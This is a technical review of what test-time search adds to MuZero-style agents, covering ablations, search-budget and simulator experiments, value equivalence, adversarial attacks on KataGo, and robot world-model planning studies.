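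Shallow search suffices in training because its improvements accumulate. A two-step search improves the policy a little at each state, the value function learns from the improvement, and the next round of searches uses better leaf values. Over hundreds of thousands of updates, information about a distant reward can travel back to the start without any single search reaching the reward. An agent on a new level has only one search per move and the leaf values it has already learned, so the success of shallow search in training is not evidence that it would be enough there.

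### The effect of a more faithful model

Test-time search might add little because the learned model is poor. To check this, Hamrick and colleagues added a self-supervised loss that trains the network to reconstruct observations from its hidden states, including the imagined ones. They reran Learn, Learn+Data and the full agent on five tasks. The observations were screen images in Minipacman and Sokoban, and body positions in Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid.

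With the new loss, agents began to improve sooner in every task except Humanoid, and the Learn variant earned some reward in Acrobot, where it had previously earned none. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the variant's original model was too poor to carry credit back along imagined paths. The results otherwise followed the same pattern, and final scores were similar. A somewhat more accurate model therefore did not make test-time search more valuable on these tasks. However, the researchers tuned the new loss only lightly, and the agents still faced nothing unfamiliar.

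### What the design leaves open

Search has three jobs, each of which can be on or off, and the experiment ran five of the eight combinations. Every variant that searches at test time also uses the full tree for both training jobs. The statistical analysis therefore includes an interaction between the two training jobs (not significant, $p = 0.28$) but none between either of them and test-time search. It also assumes that test-time search has the same effect in every task, although the table shows effects from roughly zero to 67 points.

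The missing interaction could be positive or negative. If the policy prior was trained throughout to imitate search, later searches may add little, and the 10 points would understate what search could do for a weaker prior. Or search may need networks that were trained with it, and would mislead an agent whose value function was never trained on the states that search visits. The prior is weaker on an unseen level than on a familiar one, so which of these is true directly affects how much search can help agents generalize.

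The One-Step variant is also a poor stand-in for an agent without search, because it still looks one step ahead to make its learning targets. In addition, its dynamics network trains to predict one step into the future, while those of the other variants train to predict five. Part of the 20-point gain from One-Step to Learn or to Data may thus come from training the model to predict further ahead. That possibility also weakens the finding of no interaction between the training jobs, since that finding rests on the One-Step runs.

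#### Greedier choices

Some of the gain from test-time search may come from choosing moves less randomly rather than from looking ahead. Without search, the agent samples from the policy prior, so it sometimes plays unlikely moves. With search, it samples from the visit counts, sharpened by a temperature that starts at 1 and falls by 5% every 5,000 training steps. By the end of training, the temperature is about 0.13 in Minipacman, 0.05 in Sokoban and practically zero in the control tasks, which train for five million steps. The scores in the table come from the last tenth of training, so these temperatures should apply to them. In the earlier example of ten simulations split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.13 raises the leading move's probability from 60% to 99.98%.

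Stray moves do the most harm in the tasks where search helped most. Suppose a Go agent's prior puts 2% on blunders at each of 40 moves. An agent that samples from this prior blunders at least once in 55% of games, while one that always plays the most likely move never blunders, provided that move is sound. Similarly, a stray push in Sokoban can be irreversible, and a stray action in Acrobot can upset the pendulum the agent has to keep upright. The five variants do not include the obvious control, an agent that plays the prior's most likely move without searching.

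I don't think greedier action selection explains the whole gain. According to Hamrick and colleagues, the sharpened visit counts also serve as the learning targets, so the prior should have become greedier too. Scores in Acrobot and Sokoban also rise slightly further with search budgets larger than the one used in training, which greediness alone would not explain. How much of the gain comes from lookahead is still unknown.

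#### Familiar levels

The Minipacman agents in this ablation trained on an unlimited supply of generated mazes and were tested on more mazes from the same generator. The policy prior was therefore probably trained on junctions similar to every one in the test mazes, which leaves few mistakes for search to correct. The 3% gain is weak evidence of how much search would help an agent trained on only ten mazes, a case Hamrick and colleagues tested separately. The other tasks don't test generalization to unseen levels, because none of them withholds a set of levels from training.

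### A crossed experiment in board games

In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaZero agents in Gomoku (five in a row on a 9x9 board) and full-size Go. They wrote a tactical rule that directs the search towards forced moves, such as blocking a line of four, and switched it on or off separately in training and at evaluation. Every agent searched with 32 simulations at evaluation, so the comparison measures the effect of the rule, not of search itself. The scores are the percentage of positions in which the agent found a forced defence.

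| | Gomoku, rule off at test | Gomoku, rule on at test | Go, rule off at test | Go, rule on at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the rule | 13.8 | 100 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| Trained with the rule | 26.3 | 100 | 33.8 | 99.6 |

Networks trained with the rule kept some of the benefit when it was removed at test time. Training with the rule also reduced what the rule could add at test time, by 12.6 points in Gomoku and 33.0 in Go. Li and colleagues stress that the usual comparison, between an agent with the rule in both training and testing and one with it in neither, cannot show this and overstates what the Gomoku network learned by a factor of 6.9. The size of the interaction is partly built in, though. The rule guarantees nearly perfect answers, so both scores with it on at test time are at the ceiling, and anything the network learns must reduce the rule's contribution by the same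 amount.

Their test on new patterns is more relevant to unseen levels. In one Gomoku seed, the network trained with the rule found 47 of 271 defences of familiar kinds without the rule's help, and the network trained without it found none. On 1,500 positions with arrangements absent from training, the two networks found 67 and 48, so the advantage from training with the rule fell from 17.3 percentage points to 1.3. With the rule switched on at test time, every network answered 1,461 of the 1,500 correctly.

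So what the network learned in training stayed close to the patterns it had trained on, while the help at test time worked equally well on new patterns. This is the strongest evidence for test-time search from any crossed design so far, but the rule reads the true board and is correct by construction, as a search with a perfect simulator would be. MuZero's learned model was trained on the same levels as the prior, so it also has to generalize to new ones.

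### Policies that learned from a planner and policies that did not

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) makes a comparison closer to MuZero's situation. It evaluates two robot-control agents that plan with learned models, each with its planner on and off at test time. The first, TD-MPC2, uses a planner to gather experience and to act, but does not train its policy to imitate the planner. The planner draws 512 candidate action sequences of three steps and refines them over six rounds, which takes 9,216 model queries per move. The second, BMPC, descends from TD-MPC2 but does train its policy to imitate the planner, as MuZero does.

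TD-MPC2 depends heavily on its planner. On the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes the Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid tasks, its mean score was 657 with the planner and 367 with the policy alone. On HumanoidBench, a set of harder humanoid tasks, it scored 761 with the planner and 224 without it. The planner raised BMPC's mean score on six control tasks with image input from about 487 to 504, but lowered the score on two of them.

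This is what one would expect if learning from a planner already provides most of the benefit of planning at test time. The comparison is imperfect, because the BMPC figures come from images and fewer tasks, with three seeds each, and the agents differ in other ways. Planning can also still matter after imitation. When Spieler and Behnke gave BMPC agents their own lighter planner, which refines a handful of the policy's proposals, the score on a humanoid reaching task rose from 2,117 to 4,348, while success in pressing a button fell from 100% to 67%. As in MuZero's results, the average gain was small but a few effects were large.

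A policy can also learn from lookahead during training and then act without search at test time. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) used a world model and a value network to compare four candidate actions at each of 8,042 decision points. One pass of training on the resulting preferences, without task reward, raised the policy's success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. Both rates are for the policy acting alone and sampling its actions.

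### Agents that search only at test time

Hamrick and colleagues did not test search at test time in an agent trained without it, but robotics researchers have started to use this combination by adding tree search to policies that are already trained. *V-VLAPS* (2026) builds on one such planner, which uses a pre-trained robot policy as the prior for a tree search over short chunks of actions. Without that prior, there would be too many possible action sequences for the search to be tractable.

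Adding search at test time to agents trained without it has produced mixed results, some of them poor. Lookahead often worsened the performance of Hallak and colleagues' Rainbow agents until a correction removed the bias towards overestimated positions. In *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026), an agent learned to produce plans without search. Replacing its learned planner at test time with a sampling-based search over the same fixed representation reduced its average success rate to 69.3%.

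Extra computation at test time did help a Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent had no explicit model or tree search, but it appears to have learned a search procedure inside its network. It was tested on levels where the obvious move is to push a box straight onto a target, but the agent must first clear the way into a corridor. It failed all of these levels when it had to move immediately, and solved them when given extra computation steps before its first move. An agent that acts "without search" may therefore still be planning, which makes the no-search condition of any ablation harder to interpret.

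Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, come closest to filling the gap. Their agents control a robot arm and learn by Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the return from each action in each state. The agents learn only from real experience, so search never produces a learning target, but it can choose the moves during training, at test time, or both. Dong and colleagues tested all three versions, along with the base algorithm, which does not search at all. For search that chooses moves, these are the four combinations needed to see whether the effect of searching at test time depends on searching during training.

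In this small search, the policy proposes eight actions, a world model pretrained on demonstrations predicts the states that follow, and the Q-network scores those states. By default, each level of the tree has a tenth of the weight of the level before it, so the Q-network's direct estimate of an action's value dominates and the lookahead adjusts it.

Dong and colleagues found that agents learned fastest and most consistently when they searched during both training and evaluation, rather than during only one. They explain that search during training puts better experience into the agent's memory, while search at evaluation improves the choice of action without changing the policy. One version of their method, built on the EXPO algorithm, also avoids the problem of greedier choices. EXPO already picks the action with the highest estimated return from a set of candidates, so adding the tree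 search changes the estimates without making the agent greedier. The full method still learned faster with EXPO as its base, most clearly on the harder assembly tasks.

Dong and colleagues report the comparison as learning curves, without a table of effects, so there is no figure for the interaction to compare with MuZero's 10 points. Their search relies on a Q-network. Results were substantially worse when they searched with a state-value function, the kind MuZero uses at its leaves, although they attribute part of that to a weaker underlying algorithm. They also tested the robots on the same tasks the robots had practised. MuZero results for the combination are still missing, on both familiar and new levels.

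## Changing the budget, planner and model of a trained agent

Besides switching search off, an experimenter can leave a trained agent's networks unchanged and run the search for longer, give it the true rules, or remove the policy prior that guides it. Each change makes the agent rely more on a different component, which helps to locate what limits search at test time. The agents below play levels like those they trained on, except for a Go program whose opponents steer it into positions that it misjudges.

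### More simulations than in training

Hamrick and colleagues ran their trained MuZero agents with up to 625 simulations per move, at least twelve times the training budget, in seven of their eight tasks, leaving out Go. Each seed's score is an average over 50 episodes in the Atari and control tasks and over 1,000 episodes in Minipacman and Sokoban.

At the training budget, agents scored 7.4 points higher with search than without it. At 625 simulations, they scored a median of 4.7 points below the training budget, so the extra computation appears to have erased more than half of the gain from search. The effect differed by task. Hamrick and colleagues measured it with a rank correlation between budget and score, which is +1 if every increase in budget raises the score and −1 if every increase lowers it. An asterisk marks values they could not distinguish from zero.

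| Task | Search with the learned model | Search with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | +0.77 | +0.82 |
| Sokoban | +0.72 | +0.95 |
| Humanoid | +0.32* | +0.48 |
| Cheetah | +0.25* | +0.76 |
| Hero | −0.12* | +0.08* |
| Ms. Pacman | −0.23* | +0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | +0.46 |

With the learned model, a larger budget clearly helped in only two tasks, Acrobot and Sokoban, and Hamrick and colleagues describe both gains as slight. A rank correlation measures how steadily the score rises, not by how much. The Sokoban agents already solved 96% of their puzzles at the training budget, so more search could add at most four percentage points. Acrobot had more room to improve, since its median score was 558 and its best seed reached 626.

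In Minipacman, more search made the agents worse. Deeper trees during training were also associated with lower scores in this game. The ghosts' random moves, which MuZero's deterministic dynamics network cannot represent, may explain both results, because the further the search looks ahead, the more it depends on the network's predictions of where the ghosts will be. Hamrick and colleagues suggest, more generally, that the drop at 625 simulations may come from compounding model error. But a budget that large also reduces the influence of the policy prior, so errors in the value function could cause the same drop even with a perfect model.

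Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a similar sweep in 2019 on all 57 Atari games, with agents trained at 50 simulations. The average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off, and fell a little at much larger budgets.

Schrittwieser and colleagues reported a more informative test in the later supplement to their published paper (2020). They took one Ms. Pacman network, trained at 50 simulations, and evaluated it throughout training at several budgets, including a version that always plays the policy network's most likely move. Hamrick and colleagues' five variants lacked this control. Such an agent is already as greedy as it can be, yet search still beat it at every stage of training, so lookahead contributes something beyond less random play, at least in Ms. Pacman. The evidence is limited to learning curves for one game, and the agents played the same game they had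 trained on.

In Go the benefit was much larger, and it didn't fade as training went on. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the networks with 800 simulations per move, about a tenth of a second of search, then gave them up to ten seconds, and playing strength kept improving over this hundredfold range. They attribute the smaller benefit in Atari to the model, which is presumably less accurate there than in Go. Another possible reason is that in Go a policy network is less able to learn the results of search in advance, because a game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and the best reply can depend on a single stone. In a game such as Ms. Pacman the agent often meets similar situations, so training can teach the policy most of what a search would find. If this is right, the value of extra search depends on how much of the problem the policy has already learned to solve,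 and varying the search budget on familiar levels will tend to show little benefit.

### The simulator in place of the learned model

Hamrick and colleagues repeated the sweep with the simulator to separate the two possible causes of the drop. In these runs, the trained networks supplied only the policy prior and the value estimates.

With the simulator, scores rose with the budget in every task except Hero (right-hand column of the table). In Minipacman, the correlation between budget and score went from negative to positive. The median agent lost 4.7 points at 625 simulations with the learned model. With the simulator, the median gain over the original agents was about 2 points at 25, 125 and 625 simulations. The learned model's errors therefore explain most of the harm that large budgets did, but removing them entirely raised scores very little, even with many times the usual amount of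 search.

A gain of 2 points is only limited evidence that the model is not what holds these agents back, because they were already close to the maximum score in several tasks. In Cheetah, for example, the median agent scored 897 out of a possible 1,000. The experiment can show that a better model adds little when the policy prior is already good, but not that it adds little on a level where the prior fails.

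Ms. Pacman is the exception, with a score that more than doubled at 625 simulations. Part of this gain comes from information that the agent never had. After Ms. Pacman eats a power pill, the ghosts become edible for a limited time. The agents of Hamrick and colleagues receive only the last four frames and have no memory beyond them. Those frames do not show when the ghosts will become dangerous again, so the learned model can only estimate it. A simulator contains the complete internal state of the game, including whatever timer controls the ghosts. By playing the game forward from that state, the search can determine whether a ghost six steps away will still be edible on arrival and choose which ghosts to chase.

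The comparison thus changes both the accuracy of the imagined steps and how much the agent can find out about the current state. Hamrick and colleagues warn that the gain may overstate what any realistic model could achieve. Other hidden information could cause the same problem in other environments. For example, in a game whose ghosts move at random, a simulator that copies the state of the random-number generator would reveal their moves in advance.

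The size of the Ms. Pacman gain also depends on the starting point. These agents scored about 45,000 at the training budget, so doubling their score gives roughly 90,000. The agent of Schrittwieser and colleagues averaged 243,401 while searching with its learned model. It had trained on 20 billion frames, and its encoder took in 32 frames instead of four, along with the actions that led to them. The two set-ups differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but more training and a longer input history seem to have mattered more than having perfect rules.

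Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero in Go with AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules, and gave both the same thinking time. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength even in searches of ten seconds. This comparison does not isolate the model as Hamrick and colleagues' swap does, because AlphaZero has its own networks, trained with its own search. But it shows that a learned model can be accurate enough to support searches far longer than those it trained with. Go is a favourable case, since the whole board is visible, moves have deterministic effects, and the rules are the same everywhere on the board.

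### Breadth-first search without the policy prior

Hamrick and colleagues also kept the networks but replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignores the policy prior, passes the highest return up the tree instead of an average, and plays the action with the highest return instead of the one with the most visits.

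Performance with breadth-first search collapsed at every budget tested, whether the search used the learned model or the simulator. With the simulator, the value function is the only trained component that the search still relies on. Sokoban has five actions, so a breadth-first search with five simulations tries each action once and takes the one whose next position has the highest estimated value. An agent that did this played much worse than one that sampled its moves from the policy prior without searching.

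The likely cause is the bias that Hallak and colleagues found in their Atari agents. If the policy gives an action a probability of 1%, the positions behind that action rarely enter the training data, so the network's estimates there go uncorrected. This does no harm during play because the agent seldom reaches those positions. But breadth-first search evaluates them as often as familiar ones, and taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high. Even when a simulator supplies the correct positions, their estimated values still come from the network. In a game where rewards are rare, the search finds no real reward within a few steps to override those estimates.

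Even small errors in the value function can make a wrong move look best. Sokoban's discount factor is 0.99, so a move that wastes two steps lowers the value of a solvable puzzle by only 2%. Suppose the right move is worth 0.90 and each of the other four wastes two steps, which makes them worth 0.882. If the value function is exact after the right move, which the agent nearly always plays, but has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 after the others, at least one of the four wrong moves will look better than the right one in 56% of decisions. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the figure is 83%. Some wrong moves in Sokoban are also irreversible, such as pushing a box into a corner, and an agent that often plays wrong moves will soon make one of these.

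The collapse shows that the value function's errors on unusual moves are larger than the differences in value between moves. Even small errors can be larger than those differences, so the collapse doesn't show that the value function is bad in general. MuZero's own search used the same value function with the same simulator and did not collapse. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the policy prior prevented a collapse by keeping the search among actions on which the value function had training data.

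The experiment does not quite prove this explanation, because breadth-first search removed the prior, the averaging and the visit counts all at once. A search that removed only the prior would have tested it more directly. Taking the maximum of the estimates makes any error more harmful, so it may have caused some of the collapse, and that part would shrink if the search averaged them instead.

Hamrick and colleagues also note a mathematical link between this result and the budget sweeps. If MuZero's search has a limited depth, it converges to the answer breadth-first search would give as the number of simulations approaches infinity, but stays near the policy prior when there are few simulations. Raising the budget therefore moves an agent gradually from the policy prior towards breadth-first search, and the ordinary search does well partly because it stops early.

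### A Go program with exact rules and wrong values

Breadth-first search creates the problem artificially by making the agent consider moves it would never play. In a real game, an opponent can create it by leading a strong agent into positions where its value function is wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learns through self-play, like AlphaZero, and searches with the actual rules of Go. It therefore has no model error, and any failure must come from its value function or policy prior.

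Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. The adversary's tree search used 600 visits per move (a visit is roughly equivalent to a simulation in MuZero) and sampled KataGo's moves from its policy network. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The resulting adversary loses to human amateurs. Its one winning strategy against KataGo is to lure it into forming a large ring of connected stones, surround the ring, and capture it whole. A human player would notice the danger in time. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and drops sharply only shortly before the capture, often a single move before.

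More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but slowly. Against the original network, the adversary won all of 1,000 games when KataGo played without search and 97.3% when it used 4,096 visits per move, at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. With so few games, the last two figures are each uncertain by ten percentage points or more in either direction. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

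Search may help so little because, as long as the ring stands, nearly every position in the tree contains the same misjudged group. The value estimates that KataGo backs up to each move are therefore too high by about the same amount, so they don't favor the move that saves the stones. The estimates start to differ only when some path runs far enough to include the capture. A larger budget makes that more likely, and Wang and colleagues found that KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately with more search. The policy prior adds to the delay if it gives the saving move a low probability.

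Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on a ring-shaped group and on a nearly identical position with one stone changed. The activity differed sharply in a few channels of one layer, and training KataGo on ring positions altered the same channels. This suggests that the network misreads ring positions. The shared encoder in MuZero has a similar problem, because an error in encoding a position affects every estimate built on it.

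KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary then almost never won, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the patched program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this contest with later versions of KataGo. They also trained their own defender through nine rounds in which attacker and defender improved in turn.

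| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, 2022 | none | 100% |
| | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| Patched network, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Patched network, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

Each row uses the adversary trained to beat that version, except that the four rows for the original network share one adversary. The 17.5% figure comes from only 40 games.

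In the May 2023 rows, search helped much more than it did for the original network, and the adversary's success rate fell by more than half between 4,096 and 100,000 visits. This is probably because training on ring positions had made the value function accurate on some of them, so search could reach an accurately evaluated position sooner. The nine-round defender's results are consistent with this explanation. It usually beat the adversary it had just trained on with as few as 16 visits per move but remained vulnerable with almost no search, so its defence depended on both training and search.

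More search doesn't remove the weakness, though. The 2024 adversaries still won about half their games against programs that used 65,536 visits, although 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. Tseng and colleagues also found that some attacks survive search better than others. In one attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell faster than the ring attacks' at high visit counts. Part of the reason may be that the gift is punished within a few moves, soon enough for a moderate search to find, but this can't be the whole explanation, because one of the ring attacks, which won 81% of games at 512 visits, also became much weaker when KataGo searched more.

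An earlier attack from Wang and colleagues shows how much such results depend on the attacker. Their adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ends the game while the adversary is ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When KataGo used eight visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. But when the adversary simulated KataGo's searches exactly, instead of assuming that KataGo plays directly from its policy network, it won 88%. The small amount of search had protected KataGo mainly by making its moves harder to predict.

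KataGo's losses to adversaries show a worst case for MuZero on unseen levels. Nearly every game of Go contains positions that KataGo has never met, and it plays almost all of them superbly. Finding the few kinds it plays badly took a great deal of computation. Mazes are not generated to exploit an agent's weaknesses, so a new maze is more like an ordinary game than an attack. But the losses also show a limit on what a perfect model can do. When the value function is wrong in the same way throughout the part of the tree that search can reach, knowing the exact rules does not correct the decision, and even ten million simulations per move may not be enough.

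### Test-time planning in robot world models

Recent robotics research has studied the same questions in larger models, often without retraining the networks. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the planning budget of five existing planners, each built on a frozen world model that predicts the effects of actions from camera images. These planners draw a batch of candidate action sequences, score each with the world model, draw a new batch near the best ones, and repeat, without building a search tree. In one set-up, the full budget was 30 rounds of 300 sequences, or 9,000 in total.

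Li, Li and colleagues compared smaller budgets with the full budget on the same starting situations and accepted the first smaller budget whose success rate was very probably within a set tolerance of the full budget's. The accepted budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full budget, depending on the model and the task. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, cutting one planner's budget to 26.7% of the full budget lowered its success rate from 95% to 94%. On a simple reaching task, two planners needed 80% of their budgets to keep their success rates.

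INTACT, whose model also learns to propose actions directly, needed less search than the other planners. In three of its four tasks it could use one-thirtieth of the full budget, and on the reaching task its success rate rose from 85% to 100% when it searched less. These results fit the idea that a good proposal policy makes most test-time search redundant, and that further search sometimes leads away from a good proposal. They are not evidence that planning is unnecessary, because even the smallest budgets include a round of search. The method also stops at the first budget that passes its test, so an even smaller one might have done as well.

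Two other studies from 2026 examine how well a robot can choose among a few imagined futures. Both use simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark to test Cosmos Policy, a model that generates a sequence of actions together with images of their expected results. The model proposes several candidates from one state, a scoring rule picks one, and the robot carries it out. To find out how much a perfect rule could gain, the researchers return the simulator to the same state, execute every candidate, and let the same policy finish the task. This comparison resembles the simulator swap in MuZero, except that the perfect rule uses the true outcome of the task and needs no value function.

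Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tried 16 candidates at each of 48 states. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing with knowledge of the outcomes succeeded 79.2% of the time. The whole difference came from six states, where only about one candidate in six led to success. In the other 42, either every candidate succeeded or every candidate failed.

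The scoring rules that a robot could actually use recovered little of this. In a larger test with 24 tasks and four candidates per decision, choosing by the model's own value estimate gave 66.8% success, against 65.9% with a single candidate. The uncertainty range for that gain is −1.5 to +3.2 points. None of the 17 rules tested, which included measures of image quality and judgements by a vision-language model, did better than the value estimate.

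Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, set their criteria before looking at the data and used 263 states with eight candidates each. Choosing by the model's value estimate was 1.66 points worse than choosing at random, with an interval that excludes zero. In 82% of states, all candidates had the same outcome. A perfect selection rule gained only 1.40 points, with an interval from −0.25 to +3.40 after they accounted for similarity between states from the same episode.

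The possible gain was 10.3 points in the first study and 1.4 in the second, partly because the studies measured it differently. Liu and colleagues ran each candidate twice, because the rest of an episode can succeed or fail by luck. When they picked the best candidate from the same runs they used to score it, the perfect rule appeared to gain 7.1 points. When they kept the choice separate from the scoring, the estimate fell to 1.4. Trusting the highest of several noisy numbers is the same mistake that breadth-first search makes with value estimates. Yuan and colleagues ran each candidate's continuation once, so some of their 10.3 points may also reflect luck. It is hard to tell how much, because they also used more candidates and only four tasks.

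Liu and colleagues ran each candidate twice and found 48 states in which outcomes varied at all. In 20 of these, one candidate succeeded both times while another failed both times, but randomly shuffling the outcomes would produce about 15 such states, so it remains uncertain how often the candidates really differed. They claim only that, on these tasks, this policy rarely proposed candidates that differed in a way that mattered, not that planning is useless for robots.

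Liu and colleagues also found a fault in the simulator that could affect any comparison between agents that search and agents that don't. The simulator sometimes gave the robot scrambled camera images without raising an error. This happened rarely when the policy acted directly and much more often when it planned, because planning uses the graphics hardware more heavily. An experimenter who missed the fault could have blamed the planner for decisions based on scrambled images, so they removed the affected runs before comparing the scoring rules.

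## Measuring the learned model's errors directly

Replacing the learned model with a simulator during search shows the model's errors only through the agent's score, which also depends on the value function and the policy prior. A more direct method is to give the model a sequence of actions, add up the rewards it predicts, and compare the total with the rewards the environment gives for those actions. He et al. did this for MuZero and found that the model predicts a few steps of the agent's usual behaviour well, but gets worse as the actions depart further from it.

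### What value equivalence requires

Schrittwieser and colleagues described MuZero's model as value equivalent, and Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the term a formal definition. It rests on the Bellman update, which takes any function $v$ that assigns values to states and improves it by looking one step ahead under a policy $\pi$:

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

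Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ after action $a$. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if it gives the same update as the environment for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal V$. Grimm argues that a network of limited size should use its capacity for what is needed for planning, and that a simpler model may then do as well as a complete one.

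How much simpler the model can be depends on the sets of policies and functions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), fewer models qualify as the sets grow, until only the true model is left. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extends the definition to updates that look infinitely far ahead. The choice of functions then no longer matters, and the model has to give each policy in $\Pi$ its true value. Optimal planning is guaranteed only if $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, as He and colleagues point out.

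MuZero's training covers far fewer policies than that, because it compares the model with reality only along the actions that recent versions of the agent took. In Cart Pole, for example, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. Suppose an agent never drops the pole, and its model predicts a reward of 1 and an upright pole after any action. The model gives the correct value for this agent's policy in every state the agent visits. But a search using this model would rate all actions equally, including those that topple the pole.

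Value equivalence guarantees equally little about new levels. A model that was value equivalent across all of a game's levels, treated as one environment with the layout as part of the state, would have to be right on every level. But the training loss covers only the states in the agent's stored games, so a model can fit its training mazes perfectly and still make nonsensical predictions in a new one.

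### Errors on the agent's own behaviour and on other behaviour

He and colleagues first published their study in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They trained 30 agents with different random seeds on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (a game of landing a spacecraft), and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They chose games with deterministic rules and nothing hidden from the agent because MuZero was designed for that setting. They trained the agents for 100,000 steps in Cart Pole, a million in Lunar Lander and 500,000 in Breakout, and saved each agent's networks at several points during training.

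Their measure is the value prediction error. For a sequence of $h$ actions from a given state, it is

$$\left|\,\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}\,(r^k-\bar r^k)\,\right|$$

where $r^k$ is the reward that the model predicts at step $k$ and $\bar r^k$ is the reward that the environment really pays. This is the size of the reward part of the backed-up error derived earlier, without the error at the leaf. The value function plays no role in it, so the measure tests only the encoder, the dynamics network and the reward prediction. If a sequence of ten actions in Cart Pole drops the pole after six rewards, and the model predicts that the pole stays up, the error is about 3.9 at the discount of 0.997 that the agents used.

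The error for a policy is the absolute value of the average difference over the action sequences that the policy would choose in the real environment. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in this average, so a model's error may be smaller for a policy than for the individual sequences.

#### The agent's own behaviour

The model should be most accurate for the policy that collected its training data, which is the agent's own search-based play. He and colleagues sampled states from that play and measured the model's error in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. The model had trained to predict ten steps ahead in the first two games and five in Breakout. In all three, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the horizon, and was much larger at 50 steps. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for this policy.

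#### Unlikely actions

To see what happens away from that policy, the researchers listed all 256 possible action sequences from each state, using sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to play them and computed the error for each. Less likely sequences had larger errors in every game and at every stage of training. This pattern seemed to strengthen with more training, perhaps because the agent's play became more predictable and its data therefore less varied.

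Many of those 256 sequences are ones that no sensible player would choose, so errors on them might be harmless. He and colleagues therefore also tested an agent's model from one point in training on the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the agent's later, better policies. This is a problem for planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model's estimate of that policy's value is wrong. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

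### Planning without the policy prior or the value function

An inaccurate model matters only if it leads to worse decisions, so He and colleagues also tested how well the trained agents could plan with it. In every condition, they replaced the value function's estimate at each leaf of MuZero's search with a random rollout, which plays random actions in the model from that leaf and adds up the predicted rewards. This left the model as the only source of information about the future. They capped the planning horizon at 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

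They then ran the search with either the learned model or the true rules, and with either the policy prior or a uniform prior that gives every action the same probability, testing all four combinations. They call search with the uniform prior "free search". They also ran the policy prior by itself for reference.

| Game | Planning limit | Learned model, free search | Learned model with the policy prior |
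|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 16 steps | works to some degree, far below free search with the true rules | beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | 128 steps | fails completely | beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | 32 steps | fails completely | improves with more simulations, but never beats the prior alone |

In Cart Pole, free search with the learned model needed more simulations than with the true rules, and its score levelled off lower. Even with the policy prior, planning with the learned model added much less in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander than planning with the true rules. He et al. conclude that model errors limit how far MuZero can improve on its own policy.

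The policy prior also mattered more to searches in the learned model than to searches with the true rules, except in Breakout. With the true rules, a uniform prior soon caught up with the policy prior as the number of simulations grew, but the gap persisted with the learned model, so the policy prior must do something besides save time. This led He and colleagues to the view, mentioned earlier, that the prior keeps the search on action sequences that the model predicts well. He's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Exploring Learned Abstract Models For Efficient Planning and Learning*, describes the model as poor at supporting planning "outside the box" and the prior as compensating for this. The explanation fits the ranking of action sequences, but no experiment tested it directly by varying the model's accuracy along the paths the prior prefers.

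These results probably overstate the damage that model errors do in an ordinary MuZero search. Random rollouts consist of actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly, and in Lunar Lander they could also run far beyond the ten steps that the model was trained to predict. An ordinary search with 50 simulations uses the model for shorter paths, mostly along actions that the agent favours, and then relies on the value function. Free search with random rollouts is a fair test of whether MuZero has learned the rules of the game, but it requires more accuracy from the model than MuZero's own search does.

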